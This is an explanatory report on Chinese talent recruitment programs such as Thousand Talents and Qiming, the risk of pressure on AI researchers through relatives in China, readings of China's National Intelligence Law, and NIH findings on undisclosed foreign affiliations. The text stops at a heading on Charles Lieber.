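# State talent recruitment programs and family-based leverage over foreign-born AI researchers

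## What is the concern about talent programs and relatives abroad?

A talent recruitment program is a government scheme that offers money, posts or research funds to bring in skilled people from abroad, full time or part time. China runs more than 200 of them. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and mainly sought Chinese scientists who had trained and made careers overseas. US officials worry that some of these offers draw confidential research, as well as people, out of American laboratories. A separate worry, which security specialists call family-based leverage, concerns researchers who have accepted no offer. If an engineer in California has parents in Chengdu, for example, China's security services could threaten, punish or reward the parents to influence the engineer.

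Both worries now center on artificial intelligence, because a few private companies hold technology that governments regard as strategic. These frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House intelligence committee, Feith called them "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". They also employ many people from China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, states that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of AI companies' researchers.

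### Recruitment, non-disclosure, theft and coercion

People debating this subject in public often treat four kinds of event as one, though they differ in who acts, whether anyone breaks the law, and who gets hurt.

The most common concern is lawful recruitment, in which a Chinese university, company or ministry offers a researcher a job and the researcher accepts. The harm, if it is one, is that an American employer loses a skilled person to a competitor. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a legal analysis from July 2026, describes Beijing recruiting this way through Qiming, a successor to Thousand Talents, and pursuing top researchers who have no ties to China.

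An undisclosed affiliation is a foreign post, grant or contract that a researcher fails to report to an employer or funder despite being required to. The affiliation itself may be legal, but knowingly leaving it off a federal grant application can be a crime. Hiding it from a private employer is more often a breach of contract. Even if the researcher has shared no secret information, the employer or funder loses the chance to judge whether there is a conflict of interest.

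Trade secret theft means taking confidential business information for someone else's economic benefit. An employee or an outside hacker can do it, and it is a crime whether or not a state is involved. US law calls it economic espionage when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The owner loses an advantage it paid for, as Google did in the case of Linwei Ding, an engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026.

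An official, or someone working for one, carries out the coercion, and the researcher is a victim. Threatening a person on American soil for a foreign government breaks US law, but American police have no authority over an officer who visits a researcher's parents in Chengdu. The family suffers first, and it suffers even if the researcher refuses to cooperate and no company loses any files.

In a single case, a researcher might sign a part-time contract, conceal it, copy files for the new employer, and later want to stop and receive a threat. Each step would still need its own proof, because a researcher who concealed a contract may not have copied files, and one who stole files may not have done so at a government's request.

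### What a frontier lab has to lose

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divided AI companies' secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Toner heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

A trained model consists of its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Anyone who copies it gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and can modify the model freely. This is why Toner ranks weights as the property that labs most need to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts insiders among the most significant risks to weights. However, the *International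 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Source code (the software that trains and runs the models), training data and chip designs are also files. A company can keep files on guarded servers, limit who opens them and log every copy. This security work is familiar, though not easy.

Research ideas are harder to guard. A lab learns which model design works, in what order to run the stages of training, and which promising approach failed after three months of work. Toner notes that such a secret may amount to a single sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each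 year from ideas alone. Whoever receives such an idea still needs chips, data and capable colleagues to use it.

People matter so much here because many of the ideas are in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights can pass in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, which no log records. Their study lists 44 routes by which an insight could leak. The experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from the least capable to the most. The experts were judging what could work, not counting past cases. Their ratings also cover much innocent behavior, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

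Ideas often leave labs legally. As Toner observes, researchers change employers, sometimes across borders, and take what they know with them. US law lets them keep their general skill and experience but not their former employer's trade secrets, and it can be very hard to tell whether a one-sentence insight is part of that experience or a trade secret. Lawful recruitment may therefore transfer some of the same knowledge that a spy would want.

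Some of the known losses did not involve employees. In 2023 an outside attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs. Toner describes both incidents, along with distillation, in which a rival queries a model through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on the answers.

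### The bodies involved

The Communist Party's Organization Department, which chooses people for senior posts across the party, the government and state institutions, oversaw the Thousand Talents Plan. It is separate from the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and security service. A talent contract therefore does not in itself show that the MSS has taken an interest in the person who signs it.

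The FBI investigates espionage, trade secret theft and threats by foreign governments against people living in the United States. The agencies that fund research, chiefly the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, decide which foreign posts and grants applicants must report, and can withhold money from those who do not comply. Frontier labs have the most to lose, but they mostly fund their own research, so the grant rules affect AI researchers in universities far more than those in the labs.

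### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Arguments about Chinese researchers abroad often center on Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), China's first public statute on its intelligence services. The article obliges all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets the services demand such help, and Article 10 covers their work both at home and abroad. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks dismissal, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law does not specify whether the duty in Article 7 applies to citizens in other countries.

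The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, gives the broadest reading of China's National Intelligence Law. It holds that the law binds "all Chinese everywhere" and that other countries should treat every Chinese citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is more measured, saying that the law creates "affirmative" legal responsibilities. This matches the analysis in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) by Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing, who argued that earlier statutes required citizens to help stop foreign spies, whereas this one also required them to help China's own. Tanner found no stated right to refuse and no definition of "obstruct" that would separate it from failing to help, but read the duty on individuals as apparently limited to Chinese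 citizens.

Other lawyers read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University wrote in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that the drafters meant to require citizens to gather information. Daum pointed out that the law punishes obstruction but not failure to help, and that Article 11, which comes closest to defining intelligence, concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. But Daum thought this would offer little protection in practice, because a direct request from a security officer would be hard to resist whatever the statute said.

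Sources also disagree about whether the duty applies abroad. Carlsson (2025) says in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge center on China, that it covers citizens living overseas. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling also concluded in 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens, but cautioned that it had worked from a literal reading of an English translation. The telecoms company Huawei, which had an obvious interest in the opposite conclusion, submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law has no territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's employees outside China.

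The wording probably matters less than this debate suggests. Chinese police cannot impose Article 28's fifteen-day detention on someone in San Francisco, so a Chinese engineer there who ignores a request has little to fear from it until the next trip home, unless somebody or something the engineer cares about is already in China. Carlsson similarly argues that the duty to assist is not new, that the 2017 law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, and that the state's hold over people rests more on power and custom than on any statute. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a Government of Canada publication, likewise places the law within a trend, under way since 2014, of making everyone responsible for state security.

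Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, made the structural case more strongly, arguing that the state's power to compel is "always on", whether or not it is used, because no independent court can check it. However, Cory was speaking of Chinese companies and their data, and the state can reach a company headquartered in China in ways that it cannot reach an emigrant. In either case, the existence of this power does not show how often the state uses it, a gap that the Cipher Brief's advice does not address.

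The National Intelligence Law mentions relatives only once. Article 23 provides protection for people who help the intelligence services, and for their close relatives, when someone threatens their safety. No article authorizes pressure on the family of a person who declines to help, and Article 19 forbids officers to abuse their powers or infringe citizens' rights.

### Birthplace, education, citizenship and family

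Phrases like "Chinese researchers" do not distinguish between birthplace, education, citizenship and where a person's family lives. Someone born in Shanghai may have left at the age of three, hold only a US passport and have no family left in China. A Malaysian may have taken a first degree in Beijing. A Chinese citizen's parents and siblings may all live in Vancouver. An engineer from Ohio with no Chinese ancestry may have a spouse whose parents live in Wuhan. Only the engineer clearly has close family within reach of the Chinese authorities, and a search by birthplace, degree or passport would miss this case.

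The best-known statistics count researchers by where they were educated. By one measure that Just Security cites, 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their undergraduate degrees in China. That figure indicates where talent comes from, but not what citizenship researchers hold or where their parents live. Citizenship determines whom Article 7 addresses. It also matters in US export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. When the Commerce Department briefly required licenses for foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to shut out its foreign employees of every nationality. That rule would have let a naturalized American with a mother in Nanjing keep access while excluding a Canadian with no link to China.

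The risk of coercion depends on whether a researcher has close family in China. Carlsson argues that family ties or property there can give the authorities leverage over someone abroad, whatever their citizenship. Neither the conference figure nor the double-digit estimate of Chinese nationals in AI companies measures how many researchers have such ties.

Birthplace and ancestry are the weakest guide of all, but they can affect how Beijing treats a person. According to Carlsson, China's leaders define who is Chinese partly by ethnicity and descent, and do not always respect a change of nationality. For example, they insist that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed Chinese citizenship. People of Chinese origin therefore run a higher risk of surveillance and pressure from Beijing. Some of them may need protection, but neither this risk nor having relatives in China is evidence about their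 loyalty.

### Questions for the evidence

The remaining questions are factual, and some are hard to answer. Do talent programs bring back scientists who would otherwise have stayed abroad? When American investigators found that researchers held undisclosed Chinese posts, had those researchers also passed on secrets, or had they only accepted salaries and titles? When prosecutors have proved that an employee stole from an AI company, have they also proved that a government was behind the theft?

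Evidence that China's security services put pressure on families does not establish that they have done so to obtain something from an AI researcher in the United States. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether it comes from a court's finding, an official's allegation or an unnamed source. If such cases are real but rare, a lab would have to weigh how many it would catch by screening everyone with family in China against how many good researchers it would lose.

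## How does China recruit scientists from abroad, and does it work?

The Chinese government was paying scientists to come home two decades before the Thousand Talents Plan. In 1987, its education commission set up a fund for young professors returning from abroad. By the end of 2003, the fund had given 2,218 of them a total of 144 million yuan, according to *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The payments were small, averaging about 65,000 yuan per professor, or some $9,000 at the 2024 exchange rate.

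The Hundred Talents Program followed in 1994. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs a large network of research institutes, offered research money to scientists under 45, and about 90 percent of the 2,145 people who received it came from abroad. Recipients could at first hold the award part time, but the academy ended that around 2004 because too many of them rarely appeared. The education ministry also found that few people would commit to moving for its Changjiang Scholars Program, a scheme of endowed professorships begun in 1998, but it responded by offering more part-time places.

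Li Yuanchao, who took over the Communist Party's Organization Department in 2007, thought the party could do better than the ministries had. The Thousand Talents Plan, begun the next year, aimed to bring 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55 back to China full time. It easily exceeded its numerical target. *Tim Khang Testimony* (Khang, 2025) cites an official count of 5,208 recruits by 2015. Khang works for Strider, a company that sells intelligence on this kind of risk, and was addressing the same congressional commission as Cory. Chinese media put the total at about 8,000 in 2018, by which time the government had stopped publishing figures.

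The program was less successful in its second aim. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 recruits, cited by the National Academies, 73.5 percent participated only part time. Counts of Thousand Talents recruits therefore include everyone who signed up, even though most of the early recruits had not moved back to China.

The stricter youth branch, usually called Young Thousand Talents, began in 2010. It was for researchers under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral work, and it required them to relocate full time. According to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), the program made offers to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017. Scientists born outside China could apply, but most of the researchers it attracted were born in China and had earned graduate degrees abroad.

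In 2019, while American investigators were looking into the plan's recruits, the Chinese government merged the plan's five tracks into a new High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. CSET, the Georgetown center that Toner heads, lists the old tracks as "absorbed". Reuters later identified a different program, Qiming, as the main replacement. Both accounts may be right, since several ministries recruit abroad at once and often rename their programs. By 2019, six national ministries or agencies had 13 talent programs between them, and local governments had started at least 183 more. The US Defense Department has stopped updating its list of programs because the names change so often.

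### From a list of gaps to a job offer

Recruitment under the Thousand Talents Plan started with the skills Chinese institutions lacked. In 2007 the education ministry had asked local governments to build databases of the skills they needed in education, research and innovation. It expected education officers in Chinese embassies and consulates to list Chinese-born researchers in their area, find out who was inclined to return, and keep in touch with them. An official who keeps such a list to fill professorships is doing much the same work as a corporate headhunter, though the list would also be useful to a security service.

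The party then put pressure on cities by requiring them to announce how many people they would bring home. Beijing promised 500 within five years and Guangzhou 300. Jinan, an inland provincial capital, promised 150 and sent officials to look for them in New York, Silicon Valley and Toronto. The National Academies considered Jinan's target beyond its capabilities. Missing a quota reportedly did not hurt an official's career.

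Personal contacts seem to have worked better than any of this, although the evidence is anecdotal. The National Academies also quote the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, which found that China had little success attracting high-quality people with no existing link to the country. This helps explain why the programs have concentrated on Chinese nationals and the diaspora, even though several are open to anyone.

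A Chinese university, institute or company usually agreed terms with an interested candidate and nominated them. Reviewers assessed the nomination, and the authorities then granted the award, which came on top of the employer's salary. The size of the award depended mostly on whether the recruit would move to China. The National Academies give the following terms for the two best-known programs up to 2014. "Extra pay" was a supplement to ordinary salary, and a million yuan is about $140,000 at the 2024 exchange rate.

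| Program and track | Research start-up money | Settlement allowance | Extra pay | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changjiang, full time | Usually over 2 million yuan | 500,000 to 1 million yuan | 200,000 yuan a year | Apartment of 100 to 200 square meters |
| Changjiang, part time | About 300,000 yuan | None | 30,000 yuan per month in China | Use of housing |
| Thousand Talents, full time | 3.5 million yuan | 1 to 1.5 million yuan | 400,000 yuan a year | None |
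| Thousand Talents, part time | 500,000 yuan | None | 30,000 yuan per month in China | Apartment |

Thousand Talents' part-time track called for two or three months in China each year, so the standard pay came to at most 90,000 yuan, or about $12,600. A full-time recruit could expect between 1.4 and 1.9 million yuan in allowance and extra pay in the first year, at least fifteen times as much. Individual contracts could pay far more. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, signed one that promised up to $50,000 a month.

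US officials worried more about the cheaper, part-time track. Someone who studies in the United States and then goes home takes their knowledge with them once, but a part-time recruit can carry new results on every trip and may set up a laboratory in China that mirrors the American one. Disclosure also matters much more on this track, because a part-time recruit has two employers and perhaps a federal grant, while a full-time returnee has normally resigned from the American job.

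### The contracts the Senate published

In 2019 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, a staff report that shaped much of the later American debate about these programs. According to the report, Thousand Talents recruits signed binding contracts with Chinese institutions. Some contracts required recruits to keep the arrangement secret, bring in other researchers, or get the Chinese side's permission before ending the contract. Some gave the Chinese institution ownership of what the recruit produced. The report also described "shadow labs" in China, where recruits repeated their American research.

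Individually, most of these clauses are less unusual than they sound. American universities and companies routinely claim ownership of their employees' inventions, and professors everywhere are expected to recruit students and postdocs. The clauses cause problems when the person signing already has an employer. Two institutions cannot both have sole ownership of one invention, and someone who has promised secrecy to one cannot report honestly to the other. The same contract would create few conflicts for a scientist who had resigned from an American university and moved to Wuhan, unless it covered work done before the move.

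The Senate subcommittee said that some Thousand Talents contracts contained the clauses, but it did not estimate what share. The contracts it reviewed may well have been worse than average, because they were ones that had come to its attention, and investigators look hardest at people they already suspect. Its examples therefore don't establish whether the clauses were standard or rare.

The political scientist David Zweig and a coauthor, quoted by the National Academies, held that the plan was originally meant to create an innovative society, "not to steal U.S. technology". That may well be true of the people who designed it, but a scientist bound by a secrecy clause would have the same conflict of interest whatever the plan's purpose. Under US law, contract terms of this kind now help determine which programs count as malign.

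### How other governments do it

China's standard awards were not especially large. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Professorship offers up to 5 million euros over five years to a researcher who moves to a German university from abroad. That is roughly ten times the research start-up money in a full-time Thousand Talents award, although the German sum must also cover the professor's salary. The Humboldt Foundation publishes the award's terms and announces the winners.

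Russia offers a closer comparison, because its programs include part-time posts. A research professor at ITMO University in St. Petersburg must spend at least four months a year on site, for the equivalent of about $1,136 a month. The Thousand Talents Plan paid its part-time recruits nearly four times that for each month in China. The Russian professor's duties include creating a laboratory, publishing four articles and applying twice for additional funding, so China is not alone in requiring recruits to publish papers and set up a laboratory.

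Russia's programs were much smaller than China's. Project 5-100, begun in 2012, gave 21 universities 86 billion rubles (about $1 billion) and required at least a tenth of their academic staff to be international. It failed to meet its goal of putting five universities among the world's top 100 by 2020, though the National Academies credit it with making Russian science more visible.

The Chinese programs stood out because they hired so many people who kept jobs elsewhere and because some of the contracts demanded secrecy. At first, though, the party held conferences to honor returnees, a Thousand Talents award carried great prestige, and the plan had a public website. The plan became secretive after the American investigations began.

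### Qiming

China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018 and revived the effort two years later under new names, according to *Tech war*, a 2023 Reuters investigation that ran in the South China Morning Post. Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents and interviewed anonymous sources with knowledge of the programs. The main replacement is Qiming, according to the documents, recruiters' advertisements and one of the sources. The pay figures come only from the interviews, in which three people said that signing bonuses were typically 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with subsidies for buying a home. If they are right, a Qiming bonus is two to five times the settlement allowance that Thousand Talents paid its full-time recruits.

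Two of the sources said that Qiming covers "sensitive" or "classified" fields such as semiconductors. The program does not publicize its recipients, and central government websites do not mention it, but the Beijing Institute of Technology's website identified one of its own professors as a 2021 recipient. Japan's science and technology agency, JST, also lists an "Enlightenment Plan", the English meaning of Qiming, among China's programs for attracting people from overseas. Reuters established that thousands had applied to Qiming and associated programs, but could not determine how many people the programs had recruited.

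Private recruiters now do some of the searching. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for Qiming applicants on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu. One headhunting firm, posting on a social network for academics, said a researcher could get up to 15 million yuan, and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. The post is better evidence of how headhunters advertise than of what the ministry pays. A more reliable source, a 2021 directive from the city of Huzhou, offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan for recommending candidates whom Qiming accepted. This gives employers a reason to recommend people even if they doubt those people will come.

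The maximum amounts that local governments advertise may also far exceed what most recruits receive. The city of Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, said it could invest up to 200 million yuan in each specialist recruited through the province's Kunpeng Plan. But in 2022 the city's party talent office allocated only 85 million yuan to Kunpeng and similar programs combined. Even if other city departments contributed, few recruits can have received anything close to the limit. The Kunpeng Plan aimed to recruit 200 experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022.

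Applicants have not always ended up moving to China. Zhuji, a smaller city in the same province, reported more than 200 applicants in October 2022, mostly for Qiming, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. These figures describe different years, so they do not give a rate of return. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that some scientists feared American investigations or the loss of international opportunities, and others doubted that the programs would last. Some of these scientists received offers to work in the overseas offices of Chinese chip companies instead. A company that hires a scientist this way gets the expertise, but the scientist is not counted as a returnee.

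A spokesman for the NCSC told Reuters that hiring top Western talent is "often just as good as acquiring the technology itself". However, the Reuters investigation is mostly about semiconductors and does not describe any recruits from AI companies.

### Offers in 2025 and 2026

Cities and provinces make most of the offers visible today. Strider's blog post *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Shenzhen gives qualified returnees tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies. Some Shanghai districts offer living allowances of up to nearly $300,000 to people with doctorates who have held senior positions abroad. Guangdong, Shenzhen's province, has formalized dual appointments in industry and academia. Such appointments would concern an American employer only if one of the two posts was in the United States, and Strider does not suggest that this is the case.

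Strider claims in the post, without giving a source, that Beijing's city government will launch a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe, in fields that include AI. The obvious place to check is the city's plan for 2026 to 2030, the Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), which the city's legislature approved in January. Its talent section calls for recruiting top people from around the world in key fields, giving more support to those hired from overseas, and taking in more international postdocs. Elsewhere in the plan, the city also promises easier immigration for highly skilled people. But the talent section does not mention a New Thousand Talents Program or set a target of 1,000 scientists.

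The only source so far for the program's name and size is a company with a commercial interest in the threat, though another document may mention the program. The city's general aim of recruiting abroad is official policy. A smaller Beijing scheme is easier to confirm. *When Youth is in Its Prime* (2026), an official notice about a campaign launched in May to attract overseas students, offers winners of an entrepreneurship competition up to 2 million yuan and help with settling and finding investors. The terms are public, and winning such a prize is very different from signing a secret research contract.

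China has also made it easier for foreigners to come. In 2013 it created the R visa for people with scarce skills, whose holders could get a five-year residence permit. In October 2025 it added the K visa for foreign experts in science and technology. Semafor's *China woos top foreign talent as US closes the door* (2025) contrasted this with a steep rise in the price of American visas for skilled workers. Chinese citizens do not need a visa, so the K visa does not directly help the group that the talent programs have mostly recruited. It could matter to Chinese-born scientists who have become American citizens, since China does not recognize dual nationality.

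American policy is also helping China recruit scientists. *China in Transition*, an analysis from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, points to shorter visas and more frequent refusals for Chinese researchers, and to the $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Chinese institutions have also become more attractive. In *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding* (Teng, 2026), academics describe people, especially those early in their careers, moving to China even though no government program had targeted them.

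This makes it difficult to credit the programs with the recent rise in returns. Cheng (2026), in *Opportunities, policies lure overseas talent back*, cites a count by the recruitment site Zhaopin showing that the number of returnees looking for work in mainland China rose 5 percent in 2025 to a record. Most of them will have had nothing to do with a talent program. Strider cites a LinkedIn survey in which 59 percent of Chinese doctoral students overseas planned to return, up from 38 percent a year earlier. A jump of that size in one year may partly reflect who answered, and plans are a weak guide to actual stay rates.

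### Who accepted, and what they did next

The best evidence on whether the programs work concerns the youth branch. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023) examined its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. The study used publication records, grants and career histories to compare 399 scientists who accepted the award with 73 who turned it down. *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes the results in some detail.

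Those who accepted were good, but those who declined were better and much more established. More than half of those who accepted had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs in their fields, and their publication records put them in the top 15 percent of early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames (a rough way to find a comparison group). Those who declined had published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39 for those who accepted. They were also far more likely to have held a faculty post overseas (89 percent against 14 percent), and their research grants averaged $30,365 a year against $4,439.

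The pattern is consistent with people weighing the offer against what they already had. The award offered postdocs independence, staff and a budget. Assistant professors at American universities already had these and would have had to give them up and start again.

Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They published 144 percent more papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory in most of the sciences. The returnees were running their own groups, while many of their matches were still working in groups led by someone else.

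When the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, the ratio for last-authored papers fell from 2.4 to 1.4. The program itself supplies money and staff, so the drop probably reflects how the award worked, by giving capable young scientists resources that they could not get abroad at the same age. The gains were also larger in chemistry and the life sciences, which need costly equipment and large teams.

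The returnees overtook scientists who had resembled them at the start of their careers, but this does not show that they overtook the stronger group who had declined. Matching on education and publications also cannot account for ambition or a private expectation of doing well in China, and scientists who had reason to expect success there were presumably the most likely to go. Nor does the study show how many of the 399 would have returned without the award. Some probably would have, since so few of them held faculty posts abroad.

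There is less evidence on the older, more senior recruits of the main Thousand Talents Plan, and it is more mixed. The National Academies quote one analyst who credits the programs with "notable success" in recruiting world-class experts. They also quote the Mercator Institute's more guarded view that China is improving but still far behind hubs such as the United States. Both views can be right, since the plan recruited eminent people but most gave it only a few months a year.

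None of these evaluations covered AI companies, and the youth program's results may not apply to them. AI researchers at frontier labs usually have high salaries and access to far more computing power than a new professor could buy with 3.5 million yuan. In this respect, they are probably more like the 73 scientists who declined than the 399 who accepted. A well-funded Chinese AI company could make a more competitive offer without a government talent program.

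## What did US investigations of undisclosed foreign affiliations find?

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biomedical research, began a large effort to check whether its grantees had reported their foreign posts and funding. Its inquiries concern medicine and biology rather than AI, but they give the best indication of what undisclosed Chinese posts usually involved.

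### How NIH found its cases

Scientists list their employers and funders in their papers, so a paper could show a job in China, for example, that a grantee had not disclosed to NIH. NIH staff compared grant documents with published work to find such discrepancies. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (2026), by Valdez, Runko and colleagues, reports that NIH had raised 273 cases with universities and other research institutions by June 12, 2026. NIH staff identified 135 of them, institutions reported 85 themselves, and the FBI referred 53.

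The FBI supplied 42 of the 158 cases that NIH raised with institutions in 2018 and 2019, but only 11 of the 115 since then. Cases that came from institutions' own reports rose from 20 to 65 between the same two periods.

NIH writes to the institution rather than the scientist because the institution applies for and receives the grant. For instance, it asked Harvard whether the chemist Charles Lieber had disclosed a suspected relationship with a university in Wuhan and with the Thousand Talents Plan. Chemistry World reported that Harvard based its reply on false information from Lieber. An institution may also open its own investigation, and it decides whether to discipline or dismiss the scientist.

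In *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference* (2025), Valdez, the agency's research integrity chief, told a House subcommittee that NIH worried that foreign money might be paying for work it was also funding, that a second job might take up time a scientist had promised to an NIH project, and that a scientist might own part of a foreign company that stood to gain from the research. The agency also worried about breaches of peer review, in which scientists judge each other's unpublished grant applications in confidence.

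Since 2017, NIH has received allegations about 721 scientists and has contacted institutions about fewer than 40% of them.

### Violations and lost jobs

Valdez and colleagues count a case as a serious violation if the scientist failed to disclose a grant, a talent award, a patent, a shareholding or some other financial conflict of interest. The table groups the results by how each case began, and each percentage is a share of the cases in its row.

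| Source of the case | Cases | Serious violation | Undisclosed talent award | Dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH staff | 135 | 110 (81%) | 50 (37%) | 47 (35%) |
| Institution's own report | 85 | 75 (88%) | 41 (48%) | 46 (54%) |
| FBI | 53 | 51 (96%) | 49 (92%) | 29 (55%) |
| All | 273 | 236 (86%) | 140 (51%) | 122 (45%) |

NIH completely cleared only ten of the 273 scientists. The most common failings were undisclosed affiliations, in 238 cases, and undisclosed grant support, in 197. The FBI's cases involved talent awards so often that its agents were probably working from lists of people in talent programs.

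None of these categories is theft. An undisclosed patent comes closest, since a scientist might have patented in China an invention that belonged to an American university. But NIH counts patents together with shareholdings and other financial interests, and found 54 such cases in all. Institutions or NIH removed 214 scientists from peer review, possibly as a precaution in many cases. The summary does not give the number who had leaked an application. On this evidence, the typical scientist in trouble had concealed a post and a grant. NIH's figures don't show whether some also passed on confidential results.

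NIH wrote to an institution only when it already had grounds for suspicion, so the 86 percent figure measures how often those suspicions were confirmed, not the share of scientists with Chinese ties who conceal them. Of all 721 scientists who faced an allegation, 33 percent had a serious violation, and most NIH grantees never faced an allegation.

Scientists whose own institutions reported them lost their jobs more often than those whom NIH staff identified, although the two groups had similar rates of serious violations. One likely explanation is that some institutions had already decided to dismiss the scientists before contacting NIH. A further 57 scientists kept their jobs but could no longer work on NIH grants.

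Much of this happened out of public view. Hou, in *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH*, described universities discreetly letting people go and refunding grant money. Scientists could appeal to NIH without going through their employers, but officials said none had done so. People in research told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that an institution may put its relationship with a funder ahead of defending an employee. GAO's report, *Research Security* (2026), also cites a complaint that accused scientists get too little information to answer the charge. The 122 departures include scientists who had plainly deceived their employers, but may also include some who could have defended themselves if given the chance.

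The government has recovered or been promised about $39.6 million in 55 cases, mostly through administrative settlements. Only three of the 273 cases led to a criminal conviction, and three more ended in civil settlements under the False Claims Act.

### Who came under investigation

China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases, and 202 of the scientists had identified themselves to NIH as Asian. Valdez and colleagues call the number of Asian scientists unsurprising, given how actively China recruits. Civil rights groups suspected that investigators were choosing whom to investigate by ancestry.

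GAO tested part of this suspicion on NIH's data up to 2024. If NIH had pursued Asian scientists on thinner evidence than others, a smaller share of their cases should have ended in a finding of a serious violation. GAO found no statistically significant difference in that share between races, and no sign that it differed between cases involving China and cases involving other countries. This is reasonable evidence against bias in how NIH judged cases, but much weaker evidence about how those cases came to its attention, because nobody knows how many undisclosed posts in Germany or Canada NIH would have found if it had looked as hard there as it did in China. GAO cautions that demographic figures alone cannot prove or rule out discrimination.

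NIH says its approach is risk-based and makes no assumptions about national origin. In testimony, Valdez attributed the growth in self-reporting to better awareness of the rules and said that new allegations had fallen sharply since 2020. NIH had to spend several years issuing reminders and clarifications, and it did not require scientists to personally certify their outside support until 2021, so some of the earlier omissions may have been misunderstandings. A critic quoted in JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* called the agency's enforcement "unnecessarily punitive" and read a later statement by its director as a tacit admission that it had been.

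### Charges that required no proof of spying

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to fight economic espionage, but it seldom accused academics of espionage. It prosecuted them mainly under laws against fraud, tax evasion and lying to the government. These laws are not meant to protect secrets, so a prosecutor could win a case without showing that any research was confidential or had reached China.

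The most important law was section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which prohibits false statements. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.10 False Statement to Government Agency (18 U.S.C. § 1001)*, which is used in the western states, prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction and knew both that it was untrue and that making it was unlawful. They must also prove that the statement was "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decisions or activities, whether or not the agency relied on it. Each count carries up to five years in prison.

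Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property by deception, using electronic communications such as email. Prosecutors argued that a scientist who hid a Chinese job had tricked a university out of a salary or an agency out of a grant. Besides the lie, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to cheat the victim of money or property, which is hard when the scientist did the research that the grant paid for.

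Tax charges were simpler. An American taxpayer must declare foreign income and report any foreign bank account that holds more than $10,000 at any point in the year. Written records show whether the taxpayer did so, and it doesn't matter whether the university's disclosure form was confusing.

All three criminal convictions in NIH cases fit this pattern. Lieber was convicted of making false statements and of tax offenses. Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University admitted filing a false tax return. Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University pleaded guilty to lying on grant applications and received 37 months in prison, by far the longest sentence of the three.

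### Charles Lieber

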